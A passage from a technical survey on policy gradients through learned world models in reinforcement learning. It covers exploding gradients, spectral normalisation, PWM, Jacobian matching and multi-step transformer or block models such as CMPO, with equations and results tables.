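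Of the Dreamer agents, Dreamer 4 has the strongest computational reason to avoid pathwise gradients. Differentiating through 15 imagined frames would require backpropagating through 60 passes of a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Amigo and colleagues used a separate small model for their derivatives to avoid the same computational burden. Compute is a poor explanation for DreamerV3's choice, because its model for control tasks had 18 million parameters in the first version and 12 million in the revised one.

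The lower variance of pathwise gradients also matters less with latent imagination, because rollouts in a compact latent space take so little compute that the agent can average over very many of them. DreamerV2 trained on 468 billion imagined states in each full Atari run, almost 10,000 times the number of real inputs it received.

The strongest evidence against exploding gradients as the cause is DreamerV2's result on continuous control, where backpropagation through 15 steps did substantially better than the likelihood ratio, even though walking involves contact with the ground. The revised DreamerV3 kept nearly the same rollout length when it changed estimators. For a product of 14 Jacobians to grow a thousandfold, each would have to multiply the gradient by about 1.64. That is possible in a stiff or chaotic system, but it is much faster than the growth in most of the examples so far.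 A few rollouts could still dominate the average, as *∇PO* found over 32 steps.

To settle the question for DreamerV3, an experiment would need to run both estimators in the same version of the agent, on the same continuous tasks and at several horizons, and record gradient variance as well as scores. The Dreamer papers report no such experiment. Backpropagation through learned models remains usable over moderate horizons. In 2026, *SuperMimic* trained its humanoid controller by backpropagating through 32 imagined steps.

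## Making the learned model smoother

The remedies so far shorten the rollout, change the estimator or take the states from a better source. Another is to train the model to have small derivatives, since a product of Jacobians cannot explode if each has norm 1 or less. This is possible because a neural network's derivatives depend on its architecture and weights, whereas those of a real robot or an accurate simulator follow from the physics.

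### How gradient error depends on smoothness

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out the benefit of smaller derivatives in *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods*. In their setting, the policy runs for H steps and a critic estimates the rest of the return. Their analysis covers both imagined rollouts and recorded states with inferred noise.

Let L_m, L_f and L_π be the Lipschitz constants of the learned model, the environment and the policy, with any value below 1 counted as 1. With N rollouts per gradient, and leaving out constant factors, they derive

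variance ≤ (H⁴/N) (L_m L_π)^(4H) [((1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ))² + γ^(2H)]

If L_m and L_π are both 1.1, the exponential factor is about 10 for H = 3, 2,000 for H = 10 and 93,000 for H = 15. If both are 1 or less, that factor disappears.

The bias has a similar bound. Let ε_f be the error in the model's derivatives and ε_Q the error in the critic's. Leaving out constants again,

bias ≤ H² (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) · (L_m L_f L_π²)ᴴ ε_f + H γᴴ (L_m L_π)ᴴ ε_Q

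Making the model smoother reduces L_m but cannot change L_f, which is a property of the environment. It may also increase ε_f, because a model constrained to be smooth fits abrupt changes in the environment less well.

Keeping the Lipschitz constants of the model and the policy small slows gradient growth but does not always prevent it, because the closed loop can have a larger constant than either network. For example, the model s′ = (s + a)/√2 and the policy a = s each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but together they multiply any difference between two states by √2 per step, or about 181 over 15 steps. The "constant" left out of the variance bound must therefore depend on H.

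Zhang, Liu and colleagues also derive the best rollout length for the case where all three constants are at most 1 and γ is close to 1. It is proportional to

(1/(1 − γ)) · ε_v/(ε_f + ε_v)

where ε_v is the critic's error rescaled to a single step. Longer rollouts pay off when the model's derivatives are better than the critic's. The condition on L_f rules out unstable environments, for which they expect the length to need trial and error.

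### Spectral normalisation

Their practical method is spectral normalisation, which limits the Lipschitz constant layer by layer. A layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function. Adding a constant does not change distances, and ReLU, a common activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, cannot increase them. Only W can stretch distances, by a factor of at most its largest singular value σ(W). The Lipschitz constant of the network is therefore at most the product of these values over all layers, so three layers with σ = 2 could stretch a distance up to eightfold.

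Spectral normalisation replaces each matrix W with W/σ(W), where σ(W) is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, so the product of these factors across layers becomes 1. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) can stretch a vector by more than 1, even though both its eigenvalues are 1. Repeated multiplication finds the largest stretch. The matrix turns the starting vector (1, 1) into (2, 1), a stretch of 1.58. Multiplying (2, 1) by the transpose gives (2, 3), which the matrix turns into (5, 3), a stretch of 1.617. Further rounds converge to σ = 1.618. Dividing by this value gives a matrix with rows (0.618, 0.618) and (0, 0.618), which lengthens no vector.

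The division also shrinks directions that the matrix did not stretch. The original matrix shortens vectors in one direction to 0.618 of their length, and the normalised matrix shortens them to 0.382. Different layers tend to stretch different directions, so the network as a whole may shrink distances far more than the limit requires.

### Results with and without normalisation

Zhang, Liu and colleagues normalised every layer of the model and the policy in a variant of MAAC, the algorithm of Clavera and colleagues, and tested it on simulated robots. Without normalisation, the gradient variance grew exponentially with the rollout length. Between 3 and 15 steps, the plotted variances span about ten orders of magnitude on a two-legged walker and five on a hopper. Normalisation reduced the variance at every length. They also plotted the predicted return as a surface by changing the hopper policy's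 parameters along two random directions. With 15 steps, this surface was very rough without normalisation and much smoother with it.

The training results followed the same pattern. With short rollouts, normalisation did no harm and sometimes helped. The plain method failed at 10 steps on the walker and 15 on the hopper, while the normalised version learned both tasks. The normalised version's return also depended little on rollout length, which Amos and colleagues had to keep between 2 and 4 steps on most tasks.

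A smooth model misrepresents the moment when a foot hits the ground. To measure the resulting bias in the gradients, Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated the test on a hopper and a half-cheetah in a differentiable simulator, which gave accurate gradients for comparison. The normalised version had more biased gradients but also a higher return. They concluded that variance was the main obstacle, and Onoda and colleagues later concluded the same for other simulated robots. The earlier caution about tasks other than running applies here too.

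Backpropagating through the simulator itself needed 20 times as many steps as the normalised model to reach a similar return on the hopper, and it failed on the half-cheetah. But this baseline had no critic. SHAC, which has one, learned both tasks with exact simulator gradients, so the failure does not show that a smooth model is better than exact derivatives in general.

### PWM: a smoother model and a better policy

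*PWM* (policy learning with multi-task world models; Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2024) uses milder restrictions. It takes the world model from TD-MPC2, an agent that plans its actions online in a latent space, and trains a policy by backpropagating through 16 steps of this model. Three critics estimate the return beyond those steps. The algorithm closely resembles SHAC, with the learned model in place of the simulator.

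The model's main restriction is SimNorm, a layer that splits the latent vector into groups of eight numbers and applies the softmax function to each group:

gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Each group becomes a set of positive numbers that add up to 1. In a group of two, (0, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5), (2, 0) becomes (0.88, 0.12) and (10, 0) becomes (0.99995, 0.00005), so increasing an already large input has almost no effect. Softmax at least halves the distance between any two inputs, but the weights before it can stretch distances by any factor, so the norm of the whole model's Jacobian can still exceed 1. SimNorm also keeps the latent state bounded, but derivatives can still grow large when the state is bounded, as they do in the logistic map.

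Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues first tried the idea on a version of Suh and colleagues' ball-and-wall task in which only the throwing angle varies. They fitted two small networks to 1,000 samples of the distance, which jumps at certain angles. They then ran gradient descent from the same starting angle on each network and on the true function. The optimality gap is the difference between the best possible result and the one the optimiser reached.

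| Function optimised | Model error | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 16.85 |
| Network with ReLU | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| Network with SimNorm | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The least accurate function led to the best throw. The ReLU network smoothed the jump but left a local minimum where the optimiser got stuck. This is weak evidence because it comes from one starting angle, and another might have avoided that minimum.

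Their test on the Ant is more informative. They trained three models on the same data, one with ReLU, one with the smoother activation function Mish, and one with Mish and SimNorm. The more heavily regularised models had higher training losses but led to better final policies, and the same tended to be true for three other robots. Policies trained in the less regularised models improved faster for the first million steps, then levelled off.

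This does not quite establish that less accurate models train better policies, because most of the training loss measures how well each model predicts its own latent state, and the three models have different latent spaces. A higher loss may partly reflect a different scale. Comparing the models' predictions of joint angles or rewards would have been a cleaner test.

### Results on robots and on 80 tasks

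The main comparison used five robots. The table gives the final reward relative to PPO, averaged over the middle half of ten runs.

| Robot | Action dimensions | PWM | SHAC | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| Ant | 8 | 1.46 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| ANYmal | 12 | 1.16 | 1.26 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Humanoid | 21 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Muscle-driven lower body | 152 | 1.36 | 1.44 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

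PWM and TD-MPC2 used the same model, and PWM did better on every robot, so the difference lies in how the two methods use the model. PWM beat SHAC, which had the exact derivatives, on three robots and lost to it on two, including the one with 152 action dimensions. PWM's results also varied much more between runs than SHAC's, with a standard deviation of 0.56 against 0.08 on the muscle-driven body.

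PWM also had the advantage of models already trained on 20,480 episodes per robot, which were recorded while SHAC was training and included SHAC's best behaviour. The comparison therefore shows what a policy can reach inside a smooth model once good data exist, but not whether PWM would find such behaviour from scratch.

Smoothing helped most clearly when the hopper was given a stiffer, more realistic contact model. SHAC's reward fell by 48 per cent, while PWM's and PPO's hardly changed.

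For the multi-task test, Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues trained one model with 48 million parameters on recordings of 80 tasks, 30 in simulated control and 50 in handling objects with a robot arm. They then trained a separate policy for each task inside the model, which took 9.3 minutes per task on one graphics processor. PWM earned up to 27 per cent more reward than TD-MPC2 and did not have to plan at every step.

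Part of that gain may come from using separate policies. TD-MPC2 used one policy for all the tasks, along with planning. When Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues trained a single PWM policy on the 30 control tasks, it did poorly, and so did TD-MPC2 without its planner.

### The expected signal-to-noise ratio

Low variance does not by itself make a gradient useful. Multiplying every gradient by 0.001 reduces the variance a millionfold without improving the direction. Parmas, Seno and Aoki, in their work on Total Propagation X, therefore proposed the expected signal-to-noise ratio (ESNR). If g is the gradient from a single sample,

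ESNR = E[ Σ (E[g])² / Σ Var[g] ]

Both sums are over the components of the gradient, and the outer average is over the points where the gradient is measured. If a gradient with one component has mean 2 and standard deviation 4, the ratio is 4/16 = 0.25. Averaging N independent samples multiplies the ratio by N, so 400 samples give a ratio of 100, and the typical error is then a tenth of the mean gradient. With an ESNR of 0.0001, the same accuracy requires a million samples.

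The ratio compares a gradient with its own average, not with the correct gradient, so a model that always returned the same wrong gradient would have an infinite ratio. Estimating the ratio from few samples can also make a useless gradient look useful. With 100 samples, the noise left in the average adds about 0.01 to the ratio unless one corrects for it.

Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues measured the expected signal-to-noise ratio (ESNR) of gradients on the chaotic double pendulum. They trained two versions of the TD-MPC2 model on 24,000 episodes, one to predict 3 steps ahead and the other 16. They ran the same actions through the simulator and both models for up to 50 steps, and computed the gradient from 100 samples. Both models' gradients had lower variance and a higher ESNR than the simulator's. The model trained on 16-step predictions kept its advantage over longer horizons.

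They conclude that learned models can give more informative gradients than the true dynamics, but the measurements show only that the gradients were more consistent. A model that understates how quickly trajectories separate would also give more consistent gradients, even if their average didn't point in a useful direction for the real pendulum. PWM's training results suggest that such gradients can be useful, but those results are from other robots. On the 80 tasks, training the model over 16 steps instead of 3 raised the final scores only slightly.

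### A pendulum with the opposite result

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) found that a learned model made gradients worse. In its method, a policy proposes five action sequences at each time step, and a planner improves each one by gradient ascent through the model. The planner executes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. The paper compared this planner's gradients on a single pendulum with those of Grad-MPC, an older planner that starts from random action sequences.

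With the simulator's dynamics, the gradients neither exploded nor vanished, and the ESNR stayed stable as the horizon grew. With a learned Dreamer model, the variance increased substantially, and Grad-MPC's ESNR dropped once the horizon exceeded ten steps. Dream-MPC's ESNR was much more stable in the learned model, and its variance remained bounded, though fairly large.

The difference between the two pendulums may explain much of the disagreement with PWM. The double pendulum is chaotic, so its true derivatives grow rapidly, and a smooth model can leave out that growth. A single pendulum is unstable near the upright position, but under a steady torque it is not chaotic. A learned model of the single pendulum has little growth to remove and can easily add false slopes.

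The models also differ. PWM's model is deterministic, uses SimNorm and was trained to predict several steps ahead. Dreamer's model draws a random latent state at each step, and Spieler and Behnke ran it without the extra training on multi-step predictions. The training horizon is a plausible cause because the 16-step model kept the higher ratio in the PWM experiment, and the regularisation is another.

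The starting actions also matter, because random action sequences can take a model into states absent from its training data, where its derivatives may be arbitrary. Dream-MPC starts from a trained policy's actions, and PWM's pendulum test also took its actions from a trained policy. Changing the planner improved the ratio in a learned model, so Spieler and Behnke argue that the model's architecture does not fully explain the poor results of earlier gradient-based planners.

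A planner may also tolerate worse gradients than policy learning does. It can compare several candidates and correct its plan after every action, whereas a bad policy update changes behaviour in many states. When Spieler and Behnke added their planner to Dreamer with a 15-step horizon, the average return over three seeds rose from 751 to 836 on the cheetah and from 182 to 298 on the hopper. The learned model's gradients were evidently good enough to help on these tasks.

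Testing both models on both pendulums, with the same starting actions, would distinguish between these explanations. Comparing the directions of the models' gradients with those of the simulator's gradients would show whether the more consistent gradients are also more accurate.

### What a smooth model cannot represent

A model whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 never increases the distance between two states when the actions are the same. Its Lyapunov exponents therefore cannot be positive, so it cannot reproduce a chaotic environment, or even an unstable one. Learning the model in a latent space does not remove this limit if the encoding is smooth and invertible and the states stay within a bounded region, because such a change of variables preserves the exponents.

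In the linear system s′ = 1.2s + a, a limit of 1 on the derivative with respect to the state would rule out the rippled model from the first section, whose derivative reaches 2.2, but also the correct derivative, 1.2. The closest model it would allow is s′ = s + a. Inside that model, the policy a = −0.1s looks stable and the gradients don't explode during training, because each step multiplies the state by 0.9. The policy fails in the real system, where each step multiplies the state by 1.1, so after 50 steps the state is 117 times as large as at the start.

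Such errors matter less over short rollouts that start from recorded states. After one step from s = 0.1, the model is off by only 0.02. New data from the real system can also show that a policy does not work, but a model that is not allowed to represent the instability cannot learn it from that data.

One can also set the limit higher than 1. With a limit of 1.2, the model could represent this system exactly, and its derivatives would grow by a factor of at most about 15 over 15 steps. The right limit depends on how unstable the environment is and how long the rollouts are. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between model error and gradient variance. Another option, covered in the next section, is to stop predicting one step at a time.

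### Training for accurate derivatives

One can also try to make the model's derivatives accurate rather than small, since training it to predict states does not guarantee accurate derivatives. *Gradient Information Matters in Policy Optimization by Back-Propagating Through Model* (Li et al., 2022) introduced DDPPO, an algorithm that encourages the model's directional derivatives to agree with the data. On standard control tasks, DDPPO matched or exceeded the methods it was compared with while using fewer samples.

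Recorded data contain some information about derivatives. If one transition leads from 1.00 to 1.200 and another, with the same action, from 1.01 to 1.212, the slope between them is 0.012/0.01 = 1.2. But this estimate is sensitive to noise. Independent measurement errors of 0.001 in the two outcomes would cause an error of about 0.14 in the slope.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training can be enough if the class of models is simple enough. If the prediction error is at most 0.001 everywhere and its second derivative is at most 1, the error in the slope is at most √(2 × 0.001 × 1), or about 0.045. This bound doesn't apply to the ripple 0.001 sin(1000s), whose second derivative reaches 1,000. Limiting curvature can therefore make derivatives more accurate without forcing the model to contract distances.

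With a differentiable simulator, training can compare the derivatives directly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Information Enhanced Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add such a comparison to the loss, an approach called Sobolev training:

loss = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖² + α( ‖∂ŝ′/∂s − ∂s′/∂s‖² + ‖∂ŝ′/∂a − ∂s′/∂a‖² )

Here ŝ′ is the model's prediction and α sets the weight of the derivatives. Including the derivatives helps detect errors like the ripple, whose average squared error is 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the prediction but 0.5 in the derivative, a million times larger.

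The full algorithm, MB-MIX, also averages over several rollout lengths, much like Dreamer's λ-return. It beat SHAC on all six tasks in the main comparison. On the Ant, for example, its reward was 6,363 against SHAC's 5,174. That comparison does not separate the effect of averaging from the effect of training the model on derivatives. More direct evidence for training on derivatives comes from two tasks in the Brax simulator, fetching and grasping, where models trained this way led to better policies than models trained in the usual way.

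In a chaotic system, even exact derivatives grow exponentially. Smoothing the model reduces gradient variance, sometimes by introducing the kind of model errors that derivative matching corrects.

### Matching Jacobians at perturbed states

A learned model whose derivatives are correct at the training states may still have wrong derivatives a short distance away. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh, 2026) addresses this by adding random noise to the starting states and comparing the Jacobians along the resulting trajectories.

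A one-dimensional example shows why this works. Let e(s) be the error in the learned derivative and ε a random shift with mean zero and standard deviation η. For small shifts, the average squared error is

E[e(s + ε)²] ≈ e² + η²(e′)² + η²e·e″

The first term penalises a wrong derivative at s, and the second penalises a derivative that changes at the wrong rate. The third term can have either sign but becomes small as e approaches zero. Minimising the loss therefore also trains the model to match the true curvature, without computing second derivatives. In d dimensions, there would be d³ second derivatives, while a Jacobian has d² entries.

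Kang and colleagues compared five training methods on two standard chaotic systems. The first, Lorenz 63, has three variables and a butterfly-shaped attractor, the set of states its trajectories settle into. The models learned from pairs of states 0.01 time units apart. Over that interval, the distance between two nearby trajectories typically grows by only 0.9 per cent, so predictions alone reveal little about the chaos. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds and ran 1,000 long simulations per seed. They counted a run as a failure if it left the attractor or if its largest Lyapunov exponent differed by more than 0.1 from the true value of about 0.9.

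The second system, Lorenz 96, had 396 variables. The network replaced only one term of the equations, the interaction among 36 slowly changing variables. Kang and colleagues trained it at one strength of external forcing and tested it at twice that strength, where the system is more chaotic. The table gives the failures on the first system and, for the second, the mean squared error of the 20 largest Lyapunov exponents, computed in two ways.

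| Training compares | Failures in 5,000 runs, Lorenz 63 | Exponent error on the model's own trajectory, Lorenz 96 | Exponent error on the true trajectory, Lorenz 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 5,000 | 22.9 | 0.068 |
| States, also from perturbed starts | 69 | 1.94 | 0.029 |
| States and Jacobians | 49 | 0.28 | 0.032 |
| States, Jacobians and second derivatives | 17 | 0.22 | 0.015 |
| States and Jacobians, also from perturbed starts | 0 | 0.22 | 0.018 |

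Randomised Jacobian matching, in the last row, was the only method with no failures on Lorenz 63. It did better than training on exact second derivatives, perhaps because the noise makes it learn from a neighbourhood of each state. When the models learned from three consecutive states instead of two, the average errors of the simpler methods became competitive.

### Errors from visiting the wrong states

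A Lyapunov exponent depends on the Jacobians and on the states at which they are evaluated, and the last two columns separate the errors from these two sources. Kang and colleagues first computed the exponents along each model's own trajectory, then evaluated the same learned Jacobians along the true trajectory. Using the true trajectory reduced the error by 88.6 to 99.7 per cent across the five models.

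Most of the error on Lorenz 96 therefore came from visiting the wrong states. Even the model trained only on states had fairly good Jacobians in the states the real system visits. A model reaches the wrong states because errors in its learned dynamics accumulate until it settles into behaviour that the real system never shows. The model trained on exact Jacobians drifted into oscillations that were much too large, although its exponents were nearly as accurate as those of the best models.

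The result does not hold for Lorenz 63. All four models trained on more than unperturbed states gave a more accurate largest Lyapunov exponent along their own trajectories than along the true one. The model trained on second derivatives gave 0.907 along its own trajectory and 0.824 along the true one, compared with a true value of 0.905. Errors in individual Jacobians can cancel when averaged over a trajectory, so an accurate exponent does not prove that each Jacobian is right.

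Kang and colleagues did not train any policies. Their method also needs a reference simulator that can start from any perturbed state and return its Jacobian, which a real robot cannot do. But the Lorenz 96 result fits Amigo and colleagues' finding that a network gives better gradients at states from a simulator than at states from the network's own rollouts.

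## World models that predict many steps in one call

Limiting a model's derivatives makes each Jacobian smaller but leaves just as many of them to multiply. A model can avoid the multiplication by predicting a distant state directly. To find the state after 50 steps, a step-by-step model applies the function f 50 times. A direct model g takes the starting state and all 50 actions and returns the answer in one call:

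ŝ₅₀ = g(s₀, a₀, a₁, …, a₄₉)

Backpropagation from ŝ₅₀ to a₀ then passes through g once, and the depth of g need not depend on the number of steps. Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?*, tested this on small systems over as many as 500 steps. Song and colleagues' Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization (CMPO) applies the idea to a humanoid robot with 61 action dimensions, but over only three steps.

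### Why a transformer is not enough

The central operation of a transformer is attention, a weighted average over all the items in a sequence. Attention lets the gradient pass from the end of the sequence to the beginning without going through everything in between, which helps transformers learn long-range connections in text. A transformer used as a world model might benefit in the same way.

Transformer world models usually take the full history of states and actions as input:

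ŝₜ₊₁ = h(s₀, ŝ₁, …, ŝₜ, a₀, …, aₜ)

In a rollout, the states in that history are the model's own earlier predictions. The action a₀ influences ŝ₅₀ both directly and through ŝ₁, which influences ŝ₂, and so on. Ma and colleagues call these indirect paths circuitous gradient paths. The longest one passes through 49 predicted states, as in a step-by-step model.

They prove that the policy gradient can grow exponentially with the horizon H even if the transformer's own derivatives are bounded. Let L_a be the largest derivative of the output with respect to any one action, and L_s the largest with respect to any one state. Their bound grows as L_sᴴ, which would be harmless for L_s below 1. But that expression follows only the longest path, and adding up all the paths gives faster growth. In one dimension, with every derivative at its limit, the effect Dₜ of a₀ on ŝₜ is

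D₁ = L_a,  Dₜ₊₁ = L_a + L_s(D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ)

Subtracting each line from the next gives Dₜ₊₁ = (1 + L_s)Dₜ. With L_a = 1 and L_s = 0.2, D₅₀ is 1.2⁴⁹, or about 7,600, even though no single derivative exceeds 1, because very many weak paths contribute to it.

Such growth is not inevitable. If the model weights all earlier states equally and the weights add up to 1, D₅₀ is only about 5.5. However, training on prediction error does not favour such weights.

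### Leaving out the predicted states

Ma and colleagues give the network only the first state and the actions, so gradients don't pass through predicted states. They call this an action-conditioned world model. It predicts ŝ₁ from s₀ and a₀, ŝ₂ from s₀, a₀ and a₁, and so on. In a deterministic environment this loses no information, because the first state and the actions determine every later state.

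The policy still needs the predicted states to choose its actions, which opens another detour, from ŝ₁ through the policy to a₁ and on to ŝ₂. Ma and colleagues close it by treating the policy's input as a constant in the backward pass. They also assume a deterministic policy and a known, differentiable reward that depends on the state. Under these assumptions

‖∇J‖ ≤ L_r L_π Σₜ Σₖ ‖∂ŝₜ/∂aₖ‖

where L_r bounds the derivative of the reward, L_π bounds the derivative of the policy with respect to its parameters, and k runs over the actions before step t. The policy gradient can therefore explode only if the network's own derivatives do.

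Whether models that predict many steps in one call avoid exploding gradients depends on their architecture. A plain recurrent network updates an internal state once per action, so the bound on its gradient is still exponential in the number of steps. A step-by-step model f is a special case, since a recurrent network whose update rule is f gives exactly the same policy gradient as backpropagation through f. Removing the states from the inputs therefore does not improve the gradient by itself.

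For a single layer of attention, the bound grows only as H³. A calculation that uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1 reduces this to H. Both results require bounded actions and a network whose weights don't change as the horizon grows.

### Better policies than the true dynamics gave

In one experiment, an agent pushes a block towards a wall so that it bounces back and ends up at a target. The velocity reverses abruptly at the wall, but the block's final position varies smoothly with the push. All the models learned from 100,000 recorded steps of random actions. The action-conditioned model predicted the final reward accurately across the range of pushes. The step-by-step and history models did not, because their errors compounded over the rollout.

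The double pendulum was a harder test because it is chaotic. The policy chooses only the starting angle of the inner rod. The pendulum then swings freely, and the reward depends on how close it is to a target state at the end. Ma and colleagues averaged the gradient norm over 50 random starting angles. The norm of the true gradient grew exponentially with the length of the swing. The history model's gradient exploded similarly, while the action-conditioned transformer's gradient stayed stable.

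At 100 steps, the true return was an extremely jagged function of the starting angle. The action-conditioned model produced a smooth curve with the same overall shape. Policies trained through this model did better than those trained through the simulator's exact derivatives or the other learned models. However, the task only requires choosing one number, so trying a few hundred angles in the simulator would probably solve it too.

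The remaining tests used eight control problems from the Myriad collection, such as scheduling chemotherapy, feeding bacteria that break down a pollutant, and harvesting timber. Each has between one and five state and action dimensions. The action-conditioned transformer was the only model in the main comparison that worked reliably at horizons beyond 100 steps, and at 500 steps it had the best score on every problem. With horizons of 20 and 100, it also learned from fewer environment steps than SAC and the Online Decision Transformer, which learns to choose actions directly from past trajectories and a desired return.

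These horizons are less demanding than their step counts suggest, because Ma and colleagues kept the duration of each problem fixed and divided it into smaller steps. If a disturbance triples over a whole course of treatment, it does so whether the program takes 20 steps or 500. With 500 steps, each Jacobian is closer to 1. The effect of model error, however, can grow with the number of steps. If each learned factor is 2 per cent too large, the product is too large by a factor of about 1.5 after 20 steps and about 20,000 after 500. The models predicted the change in the state, which shrinks with the step size, so their errors per step may have shrunk too. Still, the Myriad results may reflect accumulated model error more than instability in the problems.

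Ma and colleagues also replaced the transformer with an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory cell that can carry information forward almost unchanged. The LSTM also did well on Myriad, so attention was not essential there. In another experiment, they restored the gradient path through the policy, which made little or no difference to the final scores. The theory does not cover that version because it assumes this path is absent.

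### What an exact fit would require

A shorter path through the network cannot by itself make a derivative smaller, because the derivative depends only on the function and not on how a program computes it. If g matched the environment exactly for every sequence of actions, it would be the same function as f applied 50 times, and its derivatives would equal the long product of Jacobians. In the unstable linear system s′ = 1.2s + a, the derivative of s₅₀ with respect to a₀ is about 7,600 for any exact model. An exact model of a chaotic system would have derivatives as large and erratic as those of the system.

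The polynomial bound for attention does not contradict this, because it assumes fixed weights. Suppose the linear system starts from zero and an attention layer has to predict its state after 50 steps. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the matrix that scales their output must supply the total size of the response, 1 + 1.2 + … + 1.2⁴⁹, or about 45,500. For 100 steps, the total is about 4 × 10⁸. The network's weights must therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps, even though it no longer multiplies one factor per step.

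Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, prove that the training gradients of recurrent networks, including LSTMs, stay bounded if the network settles into a stable fixed point or cycle, but diverge for almost every trajectory if its dynamics are chaotic. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) adds that a recurrent network that has successfully reconstructed a chaotic system must itself be chaotic, so its gradients cannot stay bounded over long horizons.

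The gradients on the double pendulum must then be stable because the transformer failed to fit part of the dynamics. The logistic map from the first section shows how such a failure can help. Its state after 50 steps, as a function of the starting state, has more than 10¹⁴ peaks. A network of ordinary size cannot reproduce them, and the smooth prediction with the smallest average squared error is close to 0.5 everywhere. The derivative of that prediction is near zero, which is correct when the objective is the average outcome over noisy starts.

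In the linear system, the same kind of failure would be harmful, because a model that smooths away the large derivative underestimates how much the early actions matter. Direct prediction therefore helps when the network loses erratic detail but keeps the broad effect of the actions. The network did this for Ma and colleagues' double pendulum, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Myopic World Models* that direct prediction "relocates" the difficulty of predicting over a long horizon but does not eliminate it. A step-by-step model accumulates prediction error over a long horizon because it feeds its errors back into itself. A direct model avoids this, but the function it has to learn becomes harder as the horizon grows.

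Their own model encodes the whole action sequence with a transformer and predicts only the final state. To separate the effects of architecture and training, they compared it with two versions of a recurrent model, one trained on predictions up to 3 steps ahead and the other on predictions up to 100. The table gives the mean squared error on a simulated walking humanoid, in normalised units, for actions like those in the training data.

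| Steps ahead | Direct model, trained up to 100 steps | Recurrent model, trained up to 100 steps | Recurrent model, trained up to 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.345 | 0.139 |
| 16 | 0.239 | 0.258 | 0.432 |
| 100 | 0.266 | 0.300 | 0.776 |
| 200 | 0.323 | 0.348 | 0.888 |

Training on long horizons accounts for most of the improvement, and the direct architecture adds a little. Both models trained on long horizons are much worse at predicting one step than the model trained on short horizons, and the direct model's error is almost the same at 1 step as at 100. One would expect this pattern from a network that captures the broad course of the movement but loses fine detail at every horizon. Li and colleagues did not measure derivatives or train policies, so we cannot tell from the table whether the lost detail would have helped or harmed a policy gradient.

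A model that predicts one step at a time can also lose such detail. The lower-variance gradients of Georgiev and colleagues' double-pendulum models suggest this. Ma and colleagues' history model did not have this benefit on a similar pendulum, so how a model is trained and regularised may matter as much as the number of calls.

### Policies and models that work in blocks

CMPO changes both the policy and the model. It starts from TD-MPC2, the planning agent whose world model PWM also uses, and keeps most of its design. The policy reads the current latent state z₀ and outputs a block of H actions. The model takes z₀ and the whole block and outputs the next H latent states together. With H = 3, the policy is trained to maximise

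R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + γ²Q(z₂, a₂)

plus a bonus for randomness, where R is the learned reward and Q the critic. The third predicted state, z₃, serves only to train the model. After each real step, the agent executes the first action of the block, discards the other two and computes a new block.

The policy chooses every action in a block from z₀, so the later actions cannot react to the states that the model predicts. This matters little in a deterministic world with an accurate model, because the policy can in principle anticipate those states. With noise, the objective gives a slightly wrong value for a₀, because it leaves out the real agent's ability to correct its next action.

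In a step-by-step model, later actions cannot affect predictions of earlier states. The block model lacks this constraint because it is an ordinary feed-forward network that receives all three actions at once, so its prediction for z₁ can depend on a₁ and a₂, which come later. Training should teach it to ignore them, but any remaining dependence produces a gradient for a physically impossible effect.

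Song and colleagues tested CMPO on 19 tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid with hands, such as walking, running, climbing stairs, opening a door and moving cubes. With three random seeds per task and H = 3, CMPO had the highest average score and beat the other methods on most tasks. The scores for PPO, SAC, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 came from the original benchmark study, so only the comparison with Model-Augmented Actor-Critic (MAAC) used new runs.

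CMPO was also faster than TD-MPC2 on the same graphics processor:

| Task and method | 200,000 training steps | Choosing one action |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, TD-MPC2 | 3.57 hours | 40.8 ms |
| Walking, CMPO | 1.74 hours | 1.4 ms |
| Running, TD-MPC2 | 3.54 hours | 39.5 ms |
| Running, CMPO | 1.72 hours | 1.3 ms |

The thirtyfold difference in choosing an action comes mostly from planning, not from blocks. TD-MPC2 searches over many imagined action sequences before every step, while CMPO evaluates its policy once, as any agent without a planner would.

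For the real-robot test, Song and colleagues trained the four-legged Go2 to stand and walk on its hind legs. In simulation, CMPO learned to stand much earlier than SAC and tracked the commanded speed better. On the real robot, the CMPO policy stayed up for 20 seconds in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 4 of 10 for the SAC policy. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in four, so the simulation results are better evidence for CMPO's advantage than the hardware trials.

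### Can gradients explode in three steps?

Song and colleagues attribute CMPO's advantage largely to stable gradients. During training, MAAC's gradient norm oscillated strongly, while CMPO's was much steadier and stayed within a narrower range as the horizon increased.

They also combined the block policy with a step-by-step model. The table lists each variant's best average score. The version with planning adds TD-MPC2's search to the finished method.

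| Variant | Walking | Running | Stairs | Slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMPO | 954.1 | 629.2 | 60.9 | 265.8 |
| CMPO with planning | 931.1 | 864.5 | 71.9 | 391.2 |
| Block policy with a step-by-step model | 22.2 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 36.1 |

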